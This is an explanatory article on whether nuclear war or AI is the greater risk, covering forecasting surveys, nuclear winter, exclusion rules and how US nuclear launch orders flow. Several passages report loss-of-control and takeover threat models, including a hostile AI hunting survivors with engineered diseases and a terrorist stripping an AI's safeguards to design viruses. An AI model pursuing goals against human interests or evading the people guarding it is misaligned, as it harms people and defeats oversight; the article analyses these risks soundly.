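# Nuclear Risk, AI Risk, and Limits on AI in Nuclear Command and Control

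## What is being claimed about nuclear weapons and AI?

Nuclear weapons are bombs that get their energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and a large exchange of them could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought, such as spotting a missile in a radar image, writing code or planning. People who worry about the survival of civilisation cite both as dangers but disagree about how to rank them. Two claims recur in that disagreement. The nuclear-first claim is that nuclear war is a much greater danger than AI. The exclusion claim is that AI stays safe enough so long as people keep it out of a few critical systems, namely nuclear launch decisions, the food supply and the power grid. A rule that bars AI from controlling a named system is called an exclusion rule.

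Both claims use terms that writers often use loosely. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the sensors, people, procedures and communication links through which leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond, and direct nuclear forces. A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person selects or authorises the action, as when an air-defence battery waits for an officer to press "fire". It has a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when the battery fires unless the officer presses "abort". Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, and forecasting studies often set the threshold at 10% within five years, or about 800 million deaths at today's population. Extinction risk is the probability that no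 humans survive.

### The nuclear setting in 2026

Nine states hold nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put their combined inventory at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with 9,745 in military stockpiles and between 2,100 and 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert, in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The total fell slightly over the year, though people often say that arsenals are growing, because Russia and the United States still dismantle old warheads faster than states deploy new ones. SIPRI expects that to reverse, and AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* described states already moving weapons out of storage and onto delivery systems. China is building up its arsenal, and France announced in March that it would enlarge its own, as Perry World House (2026), a University of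 Pennsylvania institute, noted in a survey of the year. New START, the last agreement that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres in *As New Strategic Arms-Reduction Treaty Expires, Secretary-General Warns of Grave Moment*. President Trump had turned down a Russian offer to keep to the central limits during talks on a replacement, as Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts. In May the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without consensus for the third time in a row. The draft lost a reference to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons during the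 conference, according to United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in their joint statement.

### The claims as their holders put them

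In February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the economist Tyler Cowen compared nuclear war with rogue AI in the Marginal Revolution post *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?* He called nuclear war "the much greater large-scale risk, by far", chiefly because nuclear weapons already exist and work.

Joshua Keating, a Vox correspondent who spent months reporting on AI and nuclear weapons, said in a July 2026 podcast, "It's the nuclear weapons you should be worried about more than the AI" (Anderson, Keating and Patja, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating*, 2026). His view sounds similar to Cowen's, but Cowen compares two separate hazards, nuclear war and a rogue machine, and considers war the greater worry, while Keating is talking about AI inside the nuclear system. His reporting left him less worried that AI would seize the weapons and more worried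 that humans would use them with AI helping the process along. Someone can hold Keating's view without having any opinion about rogue superintelligence.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, makes the short version of the exclusion claim. It argues that the easy way to avoid a self-inflicted doomsday is not to give computers the capability to launch devastating weapons. EFF adds that governments must also build safeguards so that generative AI cannot forge orders to launch an attack, a condition people tend to forget when they repeat the idea.

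In May 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* that he finds it entirely plausible that AI systems will learn to improve their own code and that computers will match or surpass human thinking. But he doubts that intelligence alone would give them power. Taking over the world, he argues, would require manpower, infrastructure and raw materials, and a rogue AI would start with none of them. Lee points out that the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the atomic bomb, but building one took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman then decided how to use it. Lee therefore wants humans to keep firm control of the physical world, including power plants, factories, drones and nuclear weapons. He calls this approach "physicalism" and thinks it is easier than preventing rogue AI from existing.

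Lee's list does not include farms. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, a 2026 Noahpinion post, the economics writer Noah Smith explains why somebody might add them. Tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines in rich countries run on software, and Smith expects AI to write all of it before long. He worries that if that software stopped, through malice or failure, and too few people still knew how to repair it, people would begin to starve within weeks. He does not suggest that protecting farms would make AI safe. The familiar trio of launch, food and power therefore combines different fears held by different people.

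Philosophers have since put the reasoning behind the exclusion claim into premises. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, and it runs roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building such an AI at all, giving up control of the resources it runs on, fully automating the economy, granting it access to weapons of mass destruction, and losing the ability to shut it down.
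3. At any checkpoint, humans have an opportunity to intervene.

It follows that humans can prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions along the way. Most of the dispute concerns the third premise, because a checkpoint may be of little use if the system can out-plan and out-persuade the people guarding it. The exclusion claim is also narrower than the full argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, would deal with a doomsday computer at the earliest checkpoint: "don't build one". Lee and EFF would let people build what they like but restrict what they connect it to.

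### Why one claim can stand without the other

Keating shows how a person can accept the nuclear-first claim and doubt the exclusion claim. He worries more about the weapons than about the AI. But in Anderson and colleagues, he asks what a human in the loop amounts to if that human gets all their information from AI, and a rule about who presses the button would not resolve that concern.

The reverse combination is just as coherent. A reader could consider unrestrained AI more dangerous than nuclear war and still believe that exclusion rules would contain it. Lee comes close to this position, since he takes superintelligence seriously, never argues that nuclear war is worse, and bases his confidence on the safeguards.

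The claims are connected in one way. If the exclusion claim is true and every government obeys the rules, AI's remaining danger would be small, and nuclear war would be the greater danger more or less by default. But that ranking applies only if the rules are already in force and working, and it doesn't establish which danger is greater today.

### What it means for one risk to dominate

"Greater danger" can mean at least five things, and two honest people can give opposite answers because they have picked different ones.

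The simplest meaning is higher probability. A danger that is unlikely in any one year can become likely over many years. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that chance is constant and independent from year to year, it has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. Cowen reasons this way when he asks readers to imagine the Ukraine crisis repeated over a few centuries with more nuclear powers each time.

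A second meaning is more expected deaths, calculated by multiplying the probability of an event by the number of people it would kill. For example, a hypothetical danger with a 10% chance of killing 50 million people has 5 million expected deaths. Another with a 1% chance of killing 4 billion is one-tenth as likely but has 40 million expected deaths.

Extinction risk is the chance that nobody survives. A war that killed 5 billion people would be the worst event in history, but more than 3 billion would still be alive, so it would not count as extinction unless its aftermath killed them too. An engineered disease with a tiny chance of killing everyone would pose a greater extinction risk than such a war. Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" in this strict sense, while noting that the philosopher Toby Ord and others also count a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable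 dystopia. The choice of definition matters a great deal for nuclear war, which more obviously threatens collapse than extinction. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reported on a study in the medical journal *The Lancet* that classed both nuclear war and AI as extinction threats, while describing the likelihood of each as low.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responded to a public statement, signed by AI industry leaders among others, that called for making AI extinction risk a global priority. It objected that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and gave the example of the war in Ukraine, which had brought nuclear war close at the time. On this reasoning, an immediate danger should be dealt with first, even if a later one would do more damage. But a distant danger is also urgent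 if the remedy takes longer to develop than the danger takes to arrive.

The last sense is return on effort, meaning where the next hour or dollar would do the most good. Suppose thousands of researchers work on AI safety and nobody checks whether a new nuclear state's radar can tell a rocket from a flock of birds. A small grant for the radar might then save more lives than the same grant for AI safety, even if AI were the larger danger overall. Cowen ends his post with almost exactly this example, asking how many public intellectuals have made it their main cause and suggesting zero. That is weak evidence of neglect, since the people who fix radars are seldom public intellectuals. Comparing returns also matters only to the extent that effort spent on one risk reduces effort spent on the other. Swoboda and colleagues, writing about the supposed rivalry between present-day AI harms and extinction,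 observe that attention is not always zero-sum, and the same may be true of nuclear and AI risk.

Cowen's post switches between probability, scale and neglect. That is normal in a blog post, but nobody can test the claim that "nuclear war is the greater risk" without first specifying which of the three "greater" refers to.

### Where the two risks meet

Nuclear risk and AI risk overlap when AI has the authority to launch nuclear weapons, when it advises the people who have that authority, and when it changes the military balance. The risks are separate when AI does great harm without nuclear weapons, which it can also do. Each of these four cases calls for a different remedy.

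**AI with launch authority** is the scenario familiar from films, in which a computer decides to fire. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow, though they have not formally committed to renouncing it. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and as far as Anderson knew in July 2026, President Trump had not rescinded the agreement. This is consistent with the lack of formal commitments, because a political understanding between leaders is much weaker than a treaty. An exclusion rule for nuclear launch covers exactly this case.

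**AI that advises the people with launch authority.** Decision-support software gathers information, ranks it or recommends actions, but doesn't order them. A person still decides whether to launch, so a rule that only requires a human decision would allow this use, even though the software shapes what that person sees. Its appeal is speed, since a president might have 30 minutes or less to respond to an attack. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin think present-day systems are already dangerous in this role. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they warn that AI could amplify human blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

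**AI that changes the military balance.** Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If one country's AI became good enough at analyzing satellite and sonar data to find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines, the rival might fear losing its deterrent and decide to fire early in a crisis. This could happen even if neither country used AI in its launch procedures. Keating raises a version of this concern when he asks whether a formidable lead in AI would give an adversary an incentive to go nuclear sooner.

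Wars that begin through bad advice or a frightened rival could be counted as either nuclear risk or AI risk. Keating would count them as nuclear risk. GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026) emphasizes AI's contribution, arguing that AI probably will not end the world by itself but may make it easier for humans to trigger a catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) likewise describes AI as changing the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks. Counting such a war under only one risk skews the comparison, but if it is counted under both, adding the two totals counts the same deaths twice.

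Swoboda and colleagues divide the harms AI could cause without nuclear weapons into two groups. The first is accidents and misuse by people. The second, which includes loss of control, is AI that pursues its own goals against human interests. Smith's example of failing farm machinery could fit either group, depending on whether a person or the AI caused the failure. His greatest fear is misuse, in which a terrorist strips the safeguards from a capable AI, has it design a set of lethal viruses, and uses it to break into automated laboratories that can make them. Smith, who says he is no biologist, does not know whether this is possible.

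## Which is the greater risk, nuclear war or AI?

Forecasts so far mostly rate nuclear war as more likely than AI to cause mass death in the next few years, and AI as more likely to cause human extinction by 2100. Which is more likely to cause mass death over the whole century depends on how fast AI improves, which forecasters in 2022 badly underestimated.

### Cowen's argument and Yudkowsky's list

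Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution that nuclear war is the greater risk because it requires fewer assumptions. Nuclear weapons already exist, a government could use them tomorrow, and they destroy cities whether or not anyone has "aligned" them (alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend). In early 2022, a rogue AI still required a good deal of invention, which Cowen was unwilling to take for granted. He pointed out that economies did not grow for most of human history, and that past thinkers seem good at prediction only if we select those who became famous for getting something big right.

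Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, gives seventeen reasons why AI is the worse danger. He argues that nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity and do not copy or improve themselves. Physicists understand how they work and can calculate a bomb's power before setting it off. The factories are fairly easy to spot, and building one bomb does not let its maker deploy 100,000 more straight away. A full exchange between two nuclear powers would leave survivors. Politicians also take nuclear weapons seriously, governments have imperfect but sensible plans for them, and no venture-backed companies are racing to build bigger private arsenals. When somebody on the Manhattan Project worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere, physicists did the calculation and ruled it out with a wide margin, but nobody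 knows how to do the equivalent calculation for a superintelligence.

Cowen and Yudkowsky mostly address different questions. Cowen asks how sure anyone can be that the danger is real, while Yudkowsky assumes an AI smarter than humanity and asks how bad that would be. If such an AI never arrives, the first few items on Yudkowsky's list don't apply. If it does arrive, Cowen's point that nuclear weapons need no further invention is no longer a reason to consider them the greater danger. The weakest item on the list is probably the one about accidents. Yudkowsky is right that a full nuclear exchange would be hard to have without a human deciding on it, but a human could decide on it because of a false alarm.

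AI progress since 2022 has mainly weakened Cowen's doubts about technology. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three years earlier, a panel of skilled forecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described large advances within a single year in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and capacity to speed up AI research. The last of these brings self-improvement, one of Yudkowsky's hypotheticals, much closer. Some of Cowen's complaints about politics are also dated, since Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Cowen's remark about alignment still holds, because making AI safe would not dismantle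 any nuclear warheads.

### The 2022 tournament

The panel that misjudged the Olympiad was part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts in various fields. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other in team discussions, and then revised their forecasts. The tournament used the usual 10% threshold for catastrophe and defined extinction as a human population below 5,000, which is slightly looser than no survivors. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from a companion post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

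| Group | Nuclear catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Nuclear extinction | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 2.13% | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Domain experts | 8% | 12% | 0.55% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing their median forecasts for extinction by those for catastrophe suggests, roughly, that they expected about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about one in six AI catastrophes.

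The experts rate AI as the greater risk for both catastrophe and extinction. But the nuclear figures come from 13 nuclear specialists and the AI figures from about 30 AI specialists, so that row compares each group's estimates of the risk it studies. For a reader who trusts the nuclear specialists on war and the superforecasters on AI, nuclear war is the greater risk on both measures, at 8% against 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.55% against 0.38% for extinction.

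There are reasons to discount either group. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader quoted the tournament report's figure that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out and suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. The superforecasters, however, did worse than the experts on AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the early questions, it found that the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and the Olympiad, while the experts had given 24.6%.

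Calculating expected deaths from the superforecasters' figures also requires assuming how many people die in a catastrophe that leaves survivors. The calculation here uses the minimum for both risks, which is 800 million deaths in a world of 8 billion people.

- Nuclear war: 3.926% of 800 million, plus 0.074% of 8 billion, comes to about 37 million expected deaths.
- AI: 1.75% of 800 million, plus 0.38% of 8 billion, comes to about 44 million.

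AI becomes the slightly greater risk, with about two-thirds of its total coming from the small chance of extinction. But if the average nuclear catastrophe killed 13% of humanity instead of 10%, nuclear war would again be the greater risk. By this measure, the two risks are nearly equal in the superforecasters' estimates, which doesn't support Cowen's "by far".

The ranking also depends on the time horizon. The superforecasters gave nuclear catastrophe a 0.5% chance by 2030 and AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance, and they also ranked nuclear war as the greater extinction risk over that period. They ranked AI higher for extinction only in their forecasts for 2050 and later. For anyone in 2022 concerned mainly with the next eight years, these forecasts were good support for the claim that nuclear war was the greater risk.

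The participants' spending choices did not simply follow their probability estimates. According to Hadshar, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers. But when asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests they may have favored AI in the first case because they saw it as underfunded relative to nuclear risk.

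### Estimates since then

The largest survey of nuclear specialists came two years after the tournament. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The median participant spent nine hours on the surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought that an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe and that a war between Russia and NATO would triple it. The more worried participants cited weakening arms control as a reason for concern, and New START has since expired, so they might well give higher numbers today.

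The newest AI figures come from a panel of AI experts who answered in May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute asked for the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI, again with the 10% threshold, in two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

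| Global catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In one survey, nuclear experts gave a 5% chance of at least 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045. In the other, AI experts gave a 5% chance of more than 800 million deaths from AI by 2050 if progress is rapid, a toll some eighty times larger. If progress is slow, their estimate drops to 1%, below the 3.4% that the tournament's nuclear specialists gave for a nuclear catastrophe of that size by 2050. The AI experts did not rate nuclear war separately, but they did rate catastrophe from any cause, and the median expert attributed about 67% of that total risk to AI if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

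Much of the disagreement over which risk is greater is therefore about how fast AI will progress. The slow-progress scenario is getting harder to defend now that AI is helping to speed up AI research. The rapid scenario is still demanding, because it also requires machines to match the best human workers at physical jobs within about three years.

Other surveys give much higher or lower estimates for AI, usually because they ask about a different event or ask different people. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures where people survive without control. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a Harvard debate asked their audience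 a version of that question before the event, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI and extinction, so their answers are not representative of a wider group.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a figure at the low end. Her team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. This measures what comes to mind first, so a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

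A panel of 272 experts convened by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The panel defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a sufficiently expensive cyberattack would count without killing anyone. This broad definition helps explain why the result sounds far worse than any in the tables above.

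Individual AI researchers and executives have given figures well above the panels' medians. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, Axios reported in September 2026. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which many people may survive. Axios noted that people inside a laboratory can use "10%" as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Hubinger's figure is still far higher than any panel's median estimate for a nuclear war that ends humanity. He knows the technology well, but he also belongs to a small group who chose their careers because of this worry.

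### How many people a nuclear war would kill

Blast, heat and radiation would kill people in and around the places the warheads hit. In the models with the highest death tolls, most of the deaths come later and elsewhere, from hunger caused by nuclear winter. Cities burn, and if the fires are hot enough, they carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight for years, the surface cools, and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

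In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated how nuclear war would affect food supplies. In their smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons of roughly Hiroshima size. About 27 million people die directly, and about 255 million more are short of food by the end of the second year. In their largest, a war between the United States and Russia, about 360 million people die directly and more than 5 billion could starve. The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food. Even including famine, the smallest war would kill well under 10% of humanity, so it would not have counted as a catastrophe in the 2022 tournament. The largest would exceed that threshold several times over.

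The dispute is over how much soot would rise high enough to cool the climate. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a similar war between India and Pakistan and found that too little would rise to have much effect. Robock and colleagues objected that the simulated target was a thinly built suburb without the fuel for a firestorm. Real-world evidence is scarce, and volcanic eruptions are an imperfect substitute for burning cities. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament's forecasters disagreed along the same lines. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, and others doubted that even a global war would. A few also suspected that some nuclear-winter research was partly advocacy for disarmament, though one team admitted it could not tell whether the advocacy had led to the frightening models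 or resulted from them.

James Scouras, a nuclear analyst at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) that nuclear war is plainly a catastrophic risk but that calling it an existential one is careless. Most targets lie in the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody has much reason to bomb isolated Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra. RAND researchers who considered how an AI might cause human extinction also thought nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone.

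Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war much lower in 2024, at about six in a trillion. He multiplied the chance of nuclear use by the chance that it leads to a severe food shortage, and then by the chance that the shortage kills everyone. The superforecasters' 0.074%, spread evenly over the years to 2100, gives an annual risk more than a million times higher.

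An estimate that small is hard to believe, because the chance of a mistake in the model is so much larger than the estimate itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Grilo's model is badly wrong, and that if so the true risk is one in a million per year. That possibility alone adds one in 100 million per year, well over a thousand times his figure. A collapse might also leave the survivors exposed to some later disaster, which a model of one famine would miss. Still, he seems right that the risk is low. If billions of people would survive even the worst modelled famine, anyone who thinks nuclear war would cause extinction has to explain how the survivors would die.

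A hostile AI system might be able to kill people who would survive a nuclear war. Warheads run out, but an AI system could in principle keep attacking, and several forecasters told Hadshar's team that it might need to succeed only once. They mentioned engineered diseases, attacks on supply chains and technologies that nobody has invented yet. Sceptics in the same tournament replied that the logistics would be extremely hard, that people would fight back, and that an AI system would gain little by hunting down millions of people in remote places. Some forecasters expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because of the danger, while others expected people to hand those systems over because AI would run them much more efficiently.

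These AI mechanisms are more speculative than nuclear winter caused by soot in the stratosphere. Yet Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. The superforecasters disagreed with nearly all of his absolute estimates, but they also ranked AI above nuclear war.

### Why nobody can check these numbers

A forecast of human extinction this century can't be checked against a series of outcomes, because the century happens only once and nobody would be left to check after an extinction. By contrast, a weather forecaster who gives a 4% chance of rain on a thousand days can check whether it rained on about forty of them.

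The tournament tried to address this by rewarding people for predicting what other participants would predict. The participants who did this best gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, barely above the 0.074% that superforecasters as a whole gave for nuclear extinction. But being good at predicting other people's opinions doesn't make someone good at predicting the future, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who may already know each other's views.

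Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions has not helped settle the matter either. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on those and their estimates of long-term risk. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. The institute has not shown how much this wording affects experts' estimates.

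Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuading people, moved neither side much. They suspect participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. A 2023 follow-up, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together people chosen because they strongly disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

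Estimates of the risk of nuclear war can draw on at least some history. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and some forecasters have applied the "rule of three" to that record to put an upper limit on the annual risk. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its chance per trial is below 3/*n*. After 81 years without nuclear use in war, the limit is 3/81, or about 3.7% a year. The superforecasters' estimate of 4% by 2100 works out to only about 0.05% a year, so the record is consistent with their estimate but also with one seventy times higher. The rule also treats every year as alike, though the number of nuclear states and weapons has changed greatly since 1945.

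Near misses raise estimates of the risk of nuclear war, but there is no agreement on how much. Suppose there have been ten, including the Cuban missile crisis and false alarms such as the Soviet one in 1983. If each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was about 90%. If each had a 5% chance, it was about 60%. Avoiding war would be unsurprising in either case, so the fact that it was avoided is little help in choosing between the two figures. Forecasters also disagree about which incidents count as near misses, and governments may be keeping some secret.

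According to Williams and colleagues, 79 security experts in 2005 gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack occurred, but this is only mild evidence that the experts overestimated the risk, because their median forecast also implied an 80% chance of no attack.

This history is not evidence for or against the AI figure. The systems that worry forecasters did not exist during those eighty years, and the weaker ones used so far would have been unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity even if they had gone badly wrong.

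## How is a nuclear launch ordered, and where does AI enter?

In the United States, computers do much of the work of detecting a missile attack, but only the president can order a nuclear launch. Military crews check the order before carrying it out. Most of the debate about newer kinds of AI concerns the minutes before the president decides, when officers must work out what the sensors have detected and what the options are.

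Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, gives a detailed public account of the process. Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, wrote the study for the Federation of American Scientists. It starts from five functions that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, lists for NC3:

- detecting an attack, warning of it, and working out its size and likely targets
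- adaptive nuclear planning, which means fitting strike plans to the crisis at hand
- conferences in which the president consults and decides
- receiving and carrying out the president's orders
- managing and directing the nuclear forces

The system also has to ensure that nuclear weapons will work when properly ordered, which is called positive control, and that nobody can use them otherwise, which is called negative control. These aims conflict. Another lock on a warhead strengthens negative control but slightly weakens positive control, because a valid order could fail if the code arrives late. AI involves similar trade-offs, since software that gets an order to the missiles faster might also get a false one there faster.

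### From the first flash to the president

A long-range missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight, and American infrared satellites would probably detect the heat within a minute or so. Computers have separated missile plumes from background clutter since the first Defense Support Program satellites of the 1970s. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the technology that detects and tracks possible launches today as semi-automated, and officers still judge what it finds.

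Radar can detect the missile once it has risen above the horizon. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the polar routes, and others on Cape Cod and in California cover launches from submarines. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might fool an infrared camera, but it should not affect radar, which works by timing radio echoes. That is why dual phenomenology requires sensors working on different physical principles to confirm an attack warning. According to Hays, no unclassified US government document uses the phrase, although Pentagon guidance describes the practice.

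Checking satellites against radars protects against false alarms because both are unlikely to be wrong at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the satellites falsely indicate a large attack on one day in 1,000, and the radars do the same. If the causes are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. But if one in ten of the satellites' errors comes from software that also corrupts the radar picture, both will be wrong together about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. Merging data from different sensors is one of the main jobs people propose for AI, and it could do harm if the merged picture hides a contradiction between sensors.

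The radar coverage also has a gap to the south. The United States has shut down south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, and in 2021 China tested a weapon that can approach from that direction. Officers facing such an attack might have to wait longer for a second kind of sensor to confirm it, or might not get that confirmation at all.

Publicly disclosed AI work at this stage is experimental. The Missile Defense Agency has tried using AI to pick out missile trajectories in cluttered scenes, and Space Force researchers are exploring whether AI can tell real threats from space debris and solar reflections. The Pentagon is also adding many smaller satellites to its warning network. The main infrared satellites went through formal certification for nuclear use under secret rules, but the newer ones may contribute to warning without it. An alert from the certified satellites alone might be enough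 to wake the president. Hays considers it an unsolved problem how much weight officers should give to uncertified data, particularly after a machine-learning program has combined it with all the other data.

Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, assess whether an attack is real, but they do not control the weapons. During the Cold War, the United States kept the people who assess an attack separate from those who would launch the response, to make an accidental launch less likely. US Strategic Command is now responsible for launching a response.

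If the warning seems credible, a series of secure, scripted conference calls connects the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commanders. The first call is for reviewing the sensor data. A missile attack conference is then held to confirm the details of the launch and coordinate the response, and a final conference to oversee the sending of the order. A false alarm in November 1979 got as far as a threat assessment conference before the process stopped.

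People run these calls by talking to each other. AI could be used for decision support. Hays imagines something like a war game running in nearly real time, with software simulating how an adversary might react to each American move.

The president can join from the White House bunker, Air Force One or an E-4B, a Boeing 747 converted into a flying command post. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and secure communications equipment. The president chooses an option that planners either prepared long before or adapted to the crisis, and proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". He can ask for advice but needs nobody's consent.

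### How many minutes there are

No official timetable for these steps is public. Hays puts the total warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and only a few minutes for some missiles fired from submarines or from within the region. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, estimated that warning crews have about three minutes to make their first assessment, and that missiles would leave their silos about five minutes after the president's order. On those figures, 30 minutes of warning leaves at most 22 minutes to reach the president, brief him and get a decision, and 15 minutes of warning leaves at most seven. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

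The time pressure comes mostly from the option to launch on warning, which means retaliating after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos, and Russia knows where the silos are. A president who waits could lose many of those missiles but could still retaliate, because submarines at sea would survive. American plans include launching on warning, launching after the first explosions, and riding out the attack before responding. Hays notes that Washington is deliberately ambiguous about which it prefers. Some analysts would give up launch on warning, which would give a president far more time to decide than any software could.

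### From the president to the missile

The Pentagon's command centre, working with Strategic Command, turns the president's order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code that tells the forces what to do. The message goes out by several routes at once, including satellite and ordinary radio. To reach submarines, Navy E-6B aircraft trail long wire antennas and transmit at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater and so let the submarines stay hidden.

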